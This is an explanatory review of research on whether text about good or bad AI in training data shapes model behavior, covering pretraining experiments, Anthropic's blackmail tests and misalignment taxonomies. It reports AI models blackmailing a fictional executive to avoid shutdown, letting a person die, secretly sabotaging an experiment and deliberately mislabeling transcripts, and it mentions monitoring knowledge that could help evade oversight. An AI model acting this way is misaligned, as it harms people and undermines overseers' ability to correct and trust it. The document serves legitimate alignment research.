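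The AI Futures Project objects that fine-tuning makes documents far more salient to a model than they would be in the middle of a pretraining corpus. This is a fair objection to Hu's experiment, and answering it requires training models from scratch.

### Four models trained from scratch

Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, at about $35,000 each, on text that differed in what it said about AI. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion in midtraining. The first had ordinary text. For the second, the researchers removed nearly everything about AI. The third and fourth had ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AI systems behave badly (third) or well (fourth). These documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries.

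The researchers measured the result with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on writing about AI safety. Each puts the model in the role of an AI choosing between two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers asked every question in eight ways, with the two options in both orders.

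About two thirds of the questions had matching documents in the added text, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. The other questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows the share of misaligned choices. The figures after post-training are for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Matched questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Matched questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
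|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to topics the added documents didn't cover. The bad examples had much less effect on the base model, adding six points on the matched questions and nothing on the others.

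The gap between the first two rows is the best evidence that text already on the web makes models worse, but several problems weaken it. A model that answers at random scores 50%, so 45% is close to guessing. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most likely to choose an option because of its position, so some of its misaligned choices may reflect confusion rather than a negative picture of AI. That model also came from a pretraining run done for an earlier project. Each condition had only one run, so how much the scores would vary by chance is unknown.

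### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The model trained on good examples kept most of its advantage, at 9% compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This supports the claim that pretraining text can influence a finished assistant.

But the model whose training included text about bad AI throughout ended up at 21%, which was also better than the model trained on ordinary text. If depictions of misaligned AI simply made models misaligned, it should have been the worst of the four. Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that toxic text in pretraining can make a model safer in the end. In their account, a model trained on many examples of bad conduct learns to represent it clearly, which makes it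 easier for later training to target. A model trained on few examples of an AI deceiving its overseers may have no clear concept of this for post-training to act on.

This may be right, but it doesn't explain why the model's misaligned choices had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training and while the researchers were still adding documents about bad AI at the same rate. They found no obvious reason for the drop.

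The result also depends on timing, and self-fulfilling misalignment survived post-training when the text came late. In other versions, the researchers left pretraining unchanged and added about 500 million tokens of the same documents in midtraining, or in a short extra stage right after it. Bad examples raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices to 67% and 73%. After post-training, the rates were still 42% and 43%, compared with 34% for ordinary text.

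The researchers added less than a tenth as much text late in training as they had spread across all of it, yet the spread-out text raised the rate only to 51%. This supports the AI Futures Project's point about salience, because most web text about dangerous machines is also spread throughout training. Midtraining may be an exception, because developers fill it with text they consider high-quality, which could easily include careful research papers about deceptive AI.

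Good examples also worked when added late. Adding them in midtraining gave 14% after post-training, and adding them just afterwards gave 9%, as good as adding them throughout. Developers can therefore try different documents on an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

The average score on seven standard tests of ability fell modestly, from 49% to 45% with good examples throughout training and to 47% with good examples added late. Most of the four-point drop came from the tests of elementary science and everyday physical reasoning, where scores fell by 11 points each. The model with bad examples throughout lost 12 points on the physical reasoning test, so the drop probably did not depend on whether the examples were good or bad.

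### How far the questions reach

Picking the right letter on a multiple-choice question doesn't show how a model would act. In the question about a successor, the misaligned option openly mentions deceiving the evaluators, so a model needs to know little more than how a good AI is supposed to answer to choose the other one. Tice and colleagues describe their scores as measures of propensity. Their models were too weak for long tasks with software tools, where a model could act badly without anyone spelling out the bad option.

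The researchers also built the documents from the test questions. The held-out questions are only a partial check because they come from the same field and have the same format. A harder test was a variant in which the researchers added over 5,000 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These did much worse than documents about the situations in the test. Most of the text in a story is plot and scenery, and a small model may not generalize from a fictional AI's loyalty to decisions about evading shutdown. Stories about murderous machines may also have little effect, which would make the technical literature a greater concern than films, but nobody has compared the two.

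Ordinary training can also produce low misalignment scores. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, which are similar in size to Tice's models but were trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned option 8% and 13% of the time with the same prompt. This suggests that the documents helped partly by making up for Tice's simple post-training, which had no reinforcement learning and whose safety examples dealt mostly with users asking for harmful things. The Olmo models differ from Tice's in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the documents were useless.

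The models largely kept their scores after further training on over 700 million tokens of harmless code and quiz questions. But all four became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and the one trained on good examples was no more resistant than the rest. A better alignment prior evidently doesn't stop later training from selecting a worse character.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

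OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice's documents about good AI, another on the same amount about bad AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, largely through reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide any differences between them.

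On Tice's own questions, the three copies scored in the expected order, though closer together. That order did not hold on tests less like the documents. In conversations, copies trained on either kind of document usually behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AI did best. On a blackmail scenario, both kinds of document improved behavior, and documents about good AI improved it more. In tasks where the model acted on its own, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

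OpenAI suggests that the documents mainly made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. This explanation fits the unexpected result in Tice's experiment and counts somewhat against the idea that models imitate the machines they read about. However, this was only one test, with fairly few documents, all added late in training. The researchers also note that such documents might make a model better at noticing when it is being evaluated, in which case some of the improvement would not be real.

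Some evidence suggests that starting earlier would have helped. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted a short comment into about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Each comment is written in the first person, as an assistant judging what it has just read by a written set of principles. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only at the end.

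On moral dilemmas that the comments never addressed, the first model chose risky actions 19 percentage points less often. Late comments brought no improvement over a model without any. With a smaller model and a fifth of the text, the gap was only about 4 points, so small experiments may underestimate the effect of early text. However, late comments were enough to make the model resist users who tried to trick it into harmful answers.

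This seems to contradict Tice's finding that late documents work about as well as early ones. The most likely reason is that Tice's late documents described the situations used in the test, while Minder and colleagues tested dilemmas that were new to the model. Late text may be enough to teach a response to a familiar kind of situation, while broader values may take longer to learn. Neither team used reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether early values would have survived OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

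The benefit on the dilemmas also appeared only when post-training used the same voice as the comments, a condition Minder and colleagues call persona binding. In one experiment, third-person comments did little to improve the smaller model's grasp of the principles. Learning to speak as a character apparently affects a model more than learning from descriptions of one, but post-training still has to make that character the Assistant.

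### A few examples against millions of words

The most severe test so far examines later training that conflicts with the earlier text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples of assignments in which the charter and the price led to the same choice.

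When the two motives later conflicted, the text determined which one the model followed. A model with 110 billion parameters, trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

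The rule for weighing characters explains why so few examples were enough. Each example multiplies the odds of the profit motive, relative to the charter, by

P(example | profit) / P(example | charter)

This ratio is 1 for an example that fits both motives equally well, so even thousands of such examples don't change the odds set by the documents. Only the 164 conflicting examples do. If each multiplied the odds against the charter by 1.05, together they would multiply them by about 3,000, turning odds of 9 to 1 for the charter into more than 300 to 1 against it. The real change was less extreme but in the same direction. In CoinRun, too, a small share of varied levels made a large difference.

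In conversation, the altered model seemed no different. Its answers showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. A developer who relied on asking the model about its values would have missed the change, which is a serious problem for any experiment that measures alignment with multiple-choice questions.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In a different model, documents about the charter raised the share of charter-following choices by 34% after training on examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on tasks where both motives led to the same reward. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

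Describing rules in documents also had only a weak effect on its own. Two of the charter's rules appeared in the documents but did not determine the outcome of any later example. The largest model followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents, and the gain shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of the two rules from the documents. Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once and caution that AI companies may have better methods.

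Later training may erase the effect of such documents even if it doesn't contradict them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 3,000 documents to teach a small model compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs. The advantage disappeared after the model was trained on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Li, Wichers and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents about its intended values, then on examples of good conduct. It took fewer misaligned actions than a model given only the later training, whether that training used 1,250 examples or 80,000. In this experiment, the later training supported the documents rather than contradicting them or being unrelated to them.

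If these findings also apply to bad dispositions, developers can fairly easily remove a tendency inherited from web text in any situation they think to include in training. The tendency may remain unchanged where their training examples fit the good and the bad disposition equally well.

### Filtering, adding and labeling

Turner's proposals all change the data or how a model learns from it. According to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, the March 2025 post proposed both filtering out text about misaligned AI and giving more weight to text about good AI. On current evidence, adding good examples works better than filtering. In Tice's base models, filtering alone reduced misaligned choices to 31%, adding good examples alone reduced them to 9%, and doing both reduced them to 4%. After post-training, filtering made almost no difference to models that already had good examples.

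Filtering is also imprecise. Tice's blocklist removed about 9% of the pretraining text, including a news report on the ethics of military AI. It also removed a podcast transcript that advertised a networking course, apparently because the guest had speculated about war with another intelligent species. A better filter would make fewer such mistakes, but it would still leave the model ignorant of the dangers people want it to avoid. Many of Tice's good documents do mention harm, because they describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it.

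Filtering makes more sense for instructions than for stories. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed text about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. A model could use such knowledge whatever its disposition, and adding good examples to the training data, however many, would not remove it.

Developers can keep the bad text in the training data but label it. In conditional pretraining, they tag each document, for example as showing good or bad conduct, and the model learns to predict different behavior after each tag. They then use the good tag whenever the model is in use. This resembles the earlier example of thrillers and manuals, except that the model no longer has to infer which kind of document it is reading. The model still learns the bad conduct, however, and a prompt that resembles the bad tag might bring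 it out, as happened with inoculation prompts.

Turner also suggested controlling what a model associates with itself. Tice and colleagues tried something similar. They wrote nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name, then told the model that it was this being. The model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, but did much worse than models trained on the targeted documents. Another proposal, gradient routing, would confine what a model learns from chosen text to one part of the network, which developers could then switch off.

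### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

Some readers of the AI Futures Project's scenario thought people should stop discussing AI threats publicly, or at least that the group should. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the EA Forum, is milder. Citing the experiment by Hu and colleagues, it advises people to limit public discussion of threats that are very novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, and to share everything else openly.

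The AI Futures Project replies that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean" of human text, and that the good of getting people to think about the future far outweighs the harm one more story can do. Tice's figures allow a rough check of the first claim. A scenario of 30,000 words is about 40,000 tokens. Tice's documents about bad AI came to 5.5 billion tokens, nearly 140,000 times as many. When the researchers spread these documents over the whole of training, misaligned choices rose by six points on matched questions and not at all on others. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is also about ten times larger than Tice's, which would dilute the scenario further.

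A famous scenario's word count understates its influence, because people summarize it, argue about it and write sequels. Rewordings like these probably affect a model more than exact copies would, as in the Pangolin experiments. The group concedes that a future AI might recognize itself in an unusually accurate scenario. It also reports one expert's view that text about a specific, named model is more worrying than text about AI in general. The Jones Foods transcripts fit that view, although their number and format probably mattered too.

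The group also argues that if the problem turns out to be serious, AI companies should clean their data, since nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing the subject. It adds that if stories can make an AI bad, they can also make one good, so people who believe in the effect should be writing stories that do. Anthropic has since trained Claude on stories of this kind. The group's last reply is that a company about to switch on a superintelligence should not be relying on details like what people have written about AI. It compares this to a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything humans have written, so that its passengers beg everyone never to mention Death Valley.

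On dispositions, the group has the stronger argument. A few companies control what goes into the largest models, and they can filter, label or outweigh a document much more easily than its author can predict its effects. It also isn't clear that silence would help. Tice's model trained with bad examples throughout ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, and in OpenAI's tests, documents about bad AI often helped as much as documents about good AI.

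The case for discretion is stronger when the work describes a new, workable way to escape oversight, but mainly because a model or a person could use it. Researchers who publish such work can mark it for exclusion from training, as Anthropic does with its transcripts, but this helps only if other developers check for the markers.

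## The blackmail tests and Anthropic's explanation of them

Claude Opus 4's blackmail in a test run by Anthropic is the best-known behavior blamed on text about evil machines. A year after the test, Anthropic published a detailed explanation that is more cautious than most headlines about it.

### The 2025 test

Anthropic first reported the behavior in May 2025, when it released the model. The testers had also prompted the model to think about the long term (Fortune, 2025). A larger Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment*, followed in June and covered 16 leading models from several companies.

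According to VentureBeat, each model in this study worked inside a simulated company, where it could read email and act without asking anyone. In this version of the blackmail scenario, an executive named Kyle Johnson was having the affair, and the shutdown was set for 5 p.m. that day. Claude wrote to Johnson that his wife and the board would receive the details unless he canceled the shutdown.

The researchers applied two kinds of pressure: a threat to shut down or replace the model, and a conflict between the goal in its instructions and the company's new direction. In the version with both, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson 96% of the time, which is the figure often quoted. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 79% of the time.

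Either pressure alone could also produce harmful behavior. Some models turned to blackmail even when the replacement shared their goals, so only their own survival was at stake. In a separate scenario, which the researchers called highly contrived, most models canceled an emergency alert and let an executive die. The researchers had not seen anything like this in real use.

The similarity between competing companies' models fits inheritance from pretraining data, since the models all learn from much the same web text. But the similarity could also arise because the companies train their assistants in similar ways, or because every model faced the same scenario.

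### Why Anthropic suspected a gap in safety training

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of the blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have rewarded such conduct by mistake. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have taught Claude something that generalized badly. Or the safety training might not have covered some situations, and in those Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. They concluded that the third cause was largely responsible.

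Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, so the training hardly covered situations like the blackmail test, where the model read a company's email and sent messages on its own.

To check whether the safety training was at fault, the researchers put a smaller model through a reduced version of post-training that focused on alignment. The model's misconduct fell slightly and soon leveled off. If this training had been rewarding blackmail, the misconduct should have increased as training continued.

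That is a good argument about the safety training, but it doesn't rule out training for other purposes as a cause. The reduced version concentrated on alignment data, and a later reinforcement learning experiment used only tasks meant to make the model harmless. Neither tested whether reinforcement learning on coding and similar work had made Claude ruthless.

The appendix has better evidence on whether the behavior requires reinforcement learning. A base model further trained only on ordinary example conversations, with no reinforcement learning of its own, blackmailed in over 60% of cases. Reinforcement learning was therefore not necessary, at least not directly. But the conversations came from a production reinforcement learning run, so the base model could have copied some habits from the model that wrote them.

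### Names, stories and a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In one test of this idea, they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. They attribute the difference to the new name separating the model from the character its safety training had shaped.

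The researchers also tried to change what the model expects of AI systems in general. They had a language model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing the values and conduct it wants from Claude. The stories were clearly fictional, and the researchers didn't ask for anything about blackmail in the prompt. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on ordinary conversations. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained on the conversations alone.

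A much larger collection had a larger effect. It combined stories with documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

Some of the stories portrayed good mental health by showing characters who set boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 such stories reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although many described only minor events such as an awkward conversation with a user. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

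### Whether the gains lasted

The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment. The researchers gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a small model, three of which had already trained on documents about the constitution. The versions that were better aligned at the start remained better aligned than the others throughout.

However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested rewards that pushed the other way. They used documents, examples and rewards to train gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a short constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as math problems.

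The original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind after 60 training steps, up from 8%. The versions trained on a constitution reached 60% by then and roughly matched the original model by step 120. Before 92% of their harmful answers, these versions reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife is only a small weapon. The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

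Training on a constitution also failed to improve this model's score on the agentic misalignment test, even before training with the opposing rewards began. Two of the three versions trained this way did somewhat worse than the original model, and the third did about the same. Anthropic's success may therefore depend on its models, or on the amount and quality of its documents. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating.

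De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that later training on ordinary, harmless examples could erase a model's trained good behavior without reducing its abilities. Models that had also been trained on documents kept more of the behavior.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

Before trying documents, Anthropic tried training on situations like the test. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal unethically, had Claude respond, and kept the responses in which Claude resisted the temptation. The table shows the effect of this and other training on Claude Sonnet 4. Its figures are averages across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime), so they aren't comparable with the 65% and 19% for blackmail alone.

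| Added training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Responses that resist temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Responses that also reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More responses that reason about ethics | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice without its final revision | 3 million | 19% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of Claude acting well in situations close to the tests made little difference. To get responses that also reasoned about ethics, the researchers gave Claude instructions about values while it wrote, then removed them before training. The advice data worked as well as these responses with far fewer tokens, even though the user, rather than the AI, faced the hard choice in every conversation. Most of its benefit came from the last step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution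 better.

These results complicate the idea of a gap. If the model had only lacked examples of such situations, 10,000 of them should have helped more. It seems to have lacked reasons that carry over across situations. Anthropic's reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, also scored these scenarios unreliably, and responses chosen by its scores worked even less well than the 15% version. A reward model that can't identify good conduct in some situation leaves a gap there, but it could also reward bad conduct by accident, so the distinction between a gap and a faulty reward is not very sharp.

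Small experiments by de la Fuente and Conmy partly support the value of including reasons in training answers. They trained a model on math answers with the final result in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to math, and it boxed 10% of its answers. When each training answer also included a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 95%. But a neutral sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set of problems also raised the rate, to 63%, and the researchers can't explain why.

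They also found that a model trained on arguments for its own continued operation defended itself most strongly in new situations when those arguments were most explicit. If the same holds in pretraining, an essay that explains why a machine would resist shutdown may do more harm than a story that only shows one resisting.

### Does the remedy reveal the cause?

A remedy can work without acting on the original cause. Glasses help people whose eyesight has worsened with age, but a lack of glasses didn't make it worsen. In Anthropic's case, very different remedies worked. The stories and documents were meant to change what the model expects of an AI, while the advice data added better examples to post-training. The success of the stories doesn't show that fiction caused the blackmail, just as the success of the advice data doesn't show that a lack of such data caused it.

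A simple formula makes the difficulty clearer. Let c be the chance that a model treats a situation as one its safety training covers, and suppose that it never misbehaves when it does. Let m be its rate of misconduct when it falls back on pretraining. The overall rate is

(1 − c) · m

Suppose c starts at zero, so that m is 65%. The documents could bring the overall rate down to 19% by improving the fallback, so that m falls to 19%. Or they could leave m at 65% and raise c to 71% by teaching the model that Claude's principles apply to email as well as to chat. Documents about Claude's constitution could easily have the second effect. The stories are better evidence about the fallback because they don't have to mention Claude, but Anthropic compared them only with adding no text. In OpenAI's experiment, documents about badly behaved AI also reduced blackmail, so Anthropic's result would be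 more convincing if the stories had also been compared with documents like those.

The test with different names is probably also about c. It suggests that safety training tied good conduct to the name Claude, but it doesn't explain why the model behaves so badly under other names. A model that had learned ruthlessness from coding rewards might show the same pattern if its safety training suppressed the ruthlessness only when it was playing Claude.

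Even if the fallback hypothesis is right, science fiction may not be the cause. Pretraining text also includes articles about AI risk and many accounts of people who use secrets to save their jobs. Kutasov and colleagues write only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same emails but telling it that it is a human employee about to be fired. If it blackmailed Johnson just as often, stories about AI would be an unlikely cause.

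The evidence is therefore fairly good that the safety training had a gap and that the behavior could appear without reinforcement learning. The evidence is weaker that text about AI shaped what the model did in that gap, and Anthropic hasn't tested the effect of science fiction separately from that of other text.

### Other explanations of the blackmail

The prompt may have caused much of the behavior by giving the model a goal. In examples that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model's primary goal is to serve American interests. The model writes that blackmail is questionable, but that being shut down would end its ability to pursue this goal. That sounds more like an employee taking an instruction too far than a machine fearing death. The assigned goal isn't a complete explanation, because some models blackmailed Johnson without any conflict over goals. It also doesn't rule out the influence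 of fiction, since HAL 9000 kills the crew partly to protect its mission.

Unclear instructions may also have contributed. When the researchers told models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. The blackmail that continued despite a direct order must have another cause.

Claude blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it thought it was being evaluated. This is some evidence against the idea that Claude was continuing a story, because a model that recognizes an invented situation might be expected to play along more freely. But characters in thrillers believe that their situation is real, so Claude could have written that the scenario was real as part of the role. The researchers sorted the cases by what Claude had written and didn't control what it believed,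 so the belief may not have caused the difference.

A desire to survive is another possible explanation for the blackmail. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 blackmail transcripts from each of four open models. The researchers removed one sentence of the model's reasoning at a time and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to get rid of, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival is mostly a rationalization and the decision comes from noticing the leverage and planning how to use it.

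One possible reason is that the emails contained a secret with an obvious use. Such a detail usually matters later in a story or for the answer to a test question, so a model could have learned from either to use it. But the four models, none of which was Claude, could still have been playing a cornered machine, because a model can play that character even when a sentence about survival is removed.

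*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) attributes the blackmail to post-training instead. It argues that models learn to appease people rather than care about them, and that this appeasement turns into coercion under threat. As evidence, it cites the blackmail that occurred without a conflict over goals. Anthropic's experiments count against this explanation, since a model with very little post-training already resorted to blackmail often, and more safety training made blackmail slightly less likely.

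### What the press made of it

Anthropic made a bolder claim on X than in its technical post. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, the company wrote on X that it believed the behavior first came from online writing about evil machines that want to survive. It did not mention the gap in safety training that it named in the technical post as part of the cause.

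Some coverage went further than Anthropic's own account. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement of belief, but also reported that the company had traced the behavior to science fiction. It named Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL 9000, neither of which the technical post mentions. It also described the remedy as stories about AI characters in the same kind of situation, although Anthropic's stories did not target such situations. The article did say that the explanation might be incomplete.

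Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) both attributed the claim to Anthropic. The headline of Rogelberg's *‘Maybe me too’* (2026) referred to Claude blackmailing users, but the only victim was a fictional executive. The title quotes Elon Musk, who accepted some of the blame for the stories.

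Silicon Canals published a correction in October 2026. It withdrew its earlier claim that science fiction was the proven cause of the blackmail, and said it had overgeneralized both the 96% rate and the later results of zero.

### Results for later models

Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude models have consistently scored zero for blackmail, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5, released shortly before, scored below 1%. But Anthropic had trained both models on scenarios like the test, and in situations unlike those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models.

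Haiku 4.5 also often wrote that it recognized the scenarios as tests. For this reason, Anthropic declined to publish full results, saying in a passage Willison quotes that it didn't trust the results to represent the model's behavior in a real emergency. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger thezvi thought similar awareness was not the main reason for Sonnet 4.5's better safety results.

Anthropic did not train later models on such scenarios, which makes their scores more informative. However, these models' pretraining data may have included accounts of the blackmail test, which was widely reported. The experiments on stories and documents avoid this problem because they used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail study.

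In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of misconduct in newer models. In one simulation, an AI research agent had objected unsuccessfully to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Claude models also sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they always told the team.

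Claude did worse as a judge. Lynch and colleagues showed it transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether that model had complied. When the prompt said a "noncompliant" label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the prompt said a "compliant" label would train future models not to comply, it gave the wrong label 3% of the time.

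These rates don't show how common such behavior is, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce it and chose transcripts about issues Claude tends to care about. The failures also look quite different from blackmail, since a model that lies to protect a refusal it considers right acts more like a defiant idealist than a villain in a thriller. Training a model to reason about ethics might encourage such lying, but Lynch and colleagues did not test where the behavior came from.

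## Is inheritance from pretraining a third source of misalignment?

Kutasov and colleagues considered two standard causes for the blackmail, a faulty incentive and a bad lesson carried over from other training. They settled on another cause, a return to what the model had learned in pretraining, which has no agreed place in the usual lists of causes of misalignment. It could count as a faulty objective, a failure of generalization, or a separate source of misalignment. The classification affects what developers try when a model misbehaves.

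### The two-way classifications

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, divided the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means the training objective matches what the developers want, and inner alignment means the trained system's goal matches the training objective. The inner problem arises only if training has produced an inner optimizer. A model that repeats a superstition because it is common online doesn't need a goal of its own to do so, so its behavior isn't an inner alignment problem in this sense.

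Later classifications mostly use specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, and often present them as the only two technical sources of misalignment. They distinguish the two by the feedback a system gets in training. A failure is specification gaming if the feedback was bad, and goal misgeneralization if the feedback was good but the system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. A strict version counts feedback as good only if it rewards exactly what a competent, well-motivated AI would do. Pretraining fails that test because the log-loss rewards a model for predicting a liar's next lie. These classifications don't list imitation as a cause, but their definitions can cover it.

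Researchers don't fully agree on the two standard categories, misspecification and misgeneralization, either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, says that misspecification often comes from under-specifying the goal. Other researchers treat an under-specified goal, one that leaves several possibilities open, as the condition for misgeneralization. The paper also presents its two categories as ways that maximizing reward can lead to misaligned agency, so they don't cover behavior that a model learns by predicting text.

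The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines misspecification more broadly, to include problems with feedback "or other inputs" used to train a system to behave as intended. A corpus full of villains could be one of those inputs. The report found little evidence at the time that misgeneralization was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also names misspecification and misgeneralization.

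Research on how people might lose control of AI also often focuses on training after pretraining. According to one account reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback encourages reward hacking, misaligned internal goals and power-seeking.

### Accounts that give pretraining a place

In the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, a future system called Agent-3 could end up with several kinds of goals. The scenario's *AI Goals Forecast* lists reward itself and proxies for reward among them, and mentions predicting internet text under "Other goals".

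Evan Hubinger gives pretraining a larger role in a 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He now describes inner alignment more broadly, as making sure that models don't generalize in misaligned ways, and says that developers have already run into this problem. In early 2024 he had named three reasons why it might be hard, and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic:

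- Scaling up pretraining could produce a misaligned model by itself (5–10%).
- Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model could accidentally select a misaligned persona (10–15%).
- Large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks could create misaligned agents (20–25%).

By late 2025 he had lowered the figure for pretraining to 1–5%, because larger models had remained predictors. That figure is for a predictor turning into a coherent misaligned agent. Dispositions copied from text belong mostly under a separate category, misaligned personas, and he thinks over-the-top behavior such as blackmail clearly comes from something close to a persona based on fiction about AI. The blackmail experiments don't justify quite that much confidence.

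Hubinger classifies inherited personas under generalization, while the 2025 safety report's wording would let a reader classify the pretraining corpus under misspecification, so the same cause can fall into either of the two main categories.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris avoid this division in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). In their model, a motive gains influence if it leads to behavior that training reinforces. Everything else that makes a motive more or less likely goes into an implicit prior. They compare this loosely to Bayesian inference, which suggests the formula

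P(motive | training) ∝ P(motive) × F(motive)

Here P(motive) is the prior, and F(motive) measures how strongly training favors the behavior the motive produces. Pretraining contributes to the prior, along with other factors. Training may favor motives that are simple to represent or quick to act on, and some broad types of motive may be more likely just because they include many goals. Mallen and Shlegeris think pretraining still substantially influences current models after reinforcement learning, but they don't treat it as a separate cause of misalignment.

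### The case for a third category

The model that learned to predict "refused" 70% of the time gave developers the accurate predictions they wanted from pretraining, without exploiting a loophole. If the texts had shown obedient machines 70% of the time, the same objective would have taught it to predict obedience.

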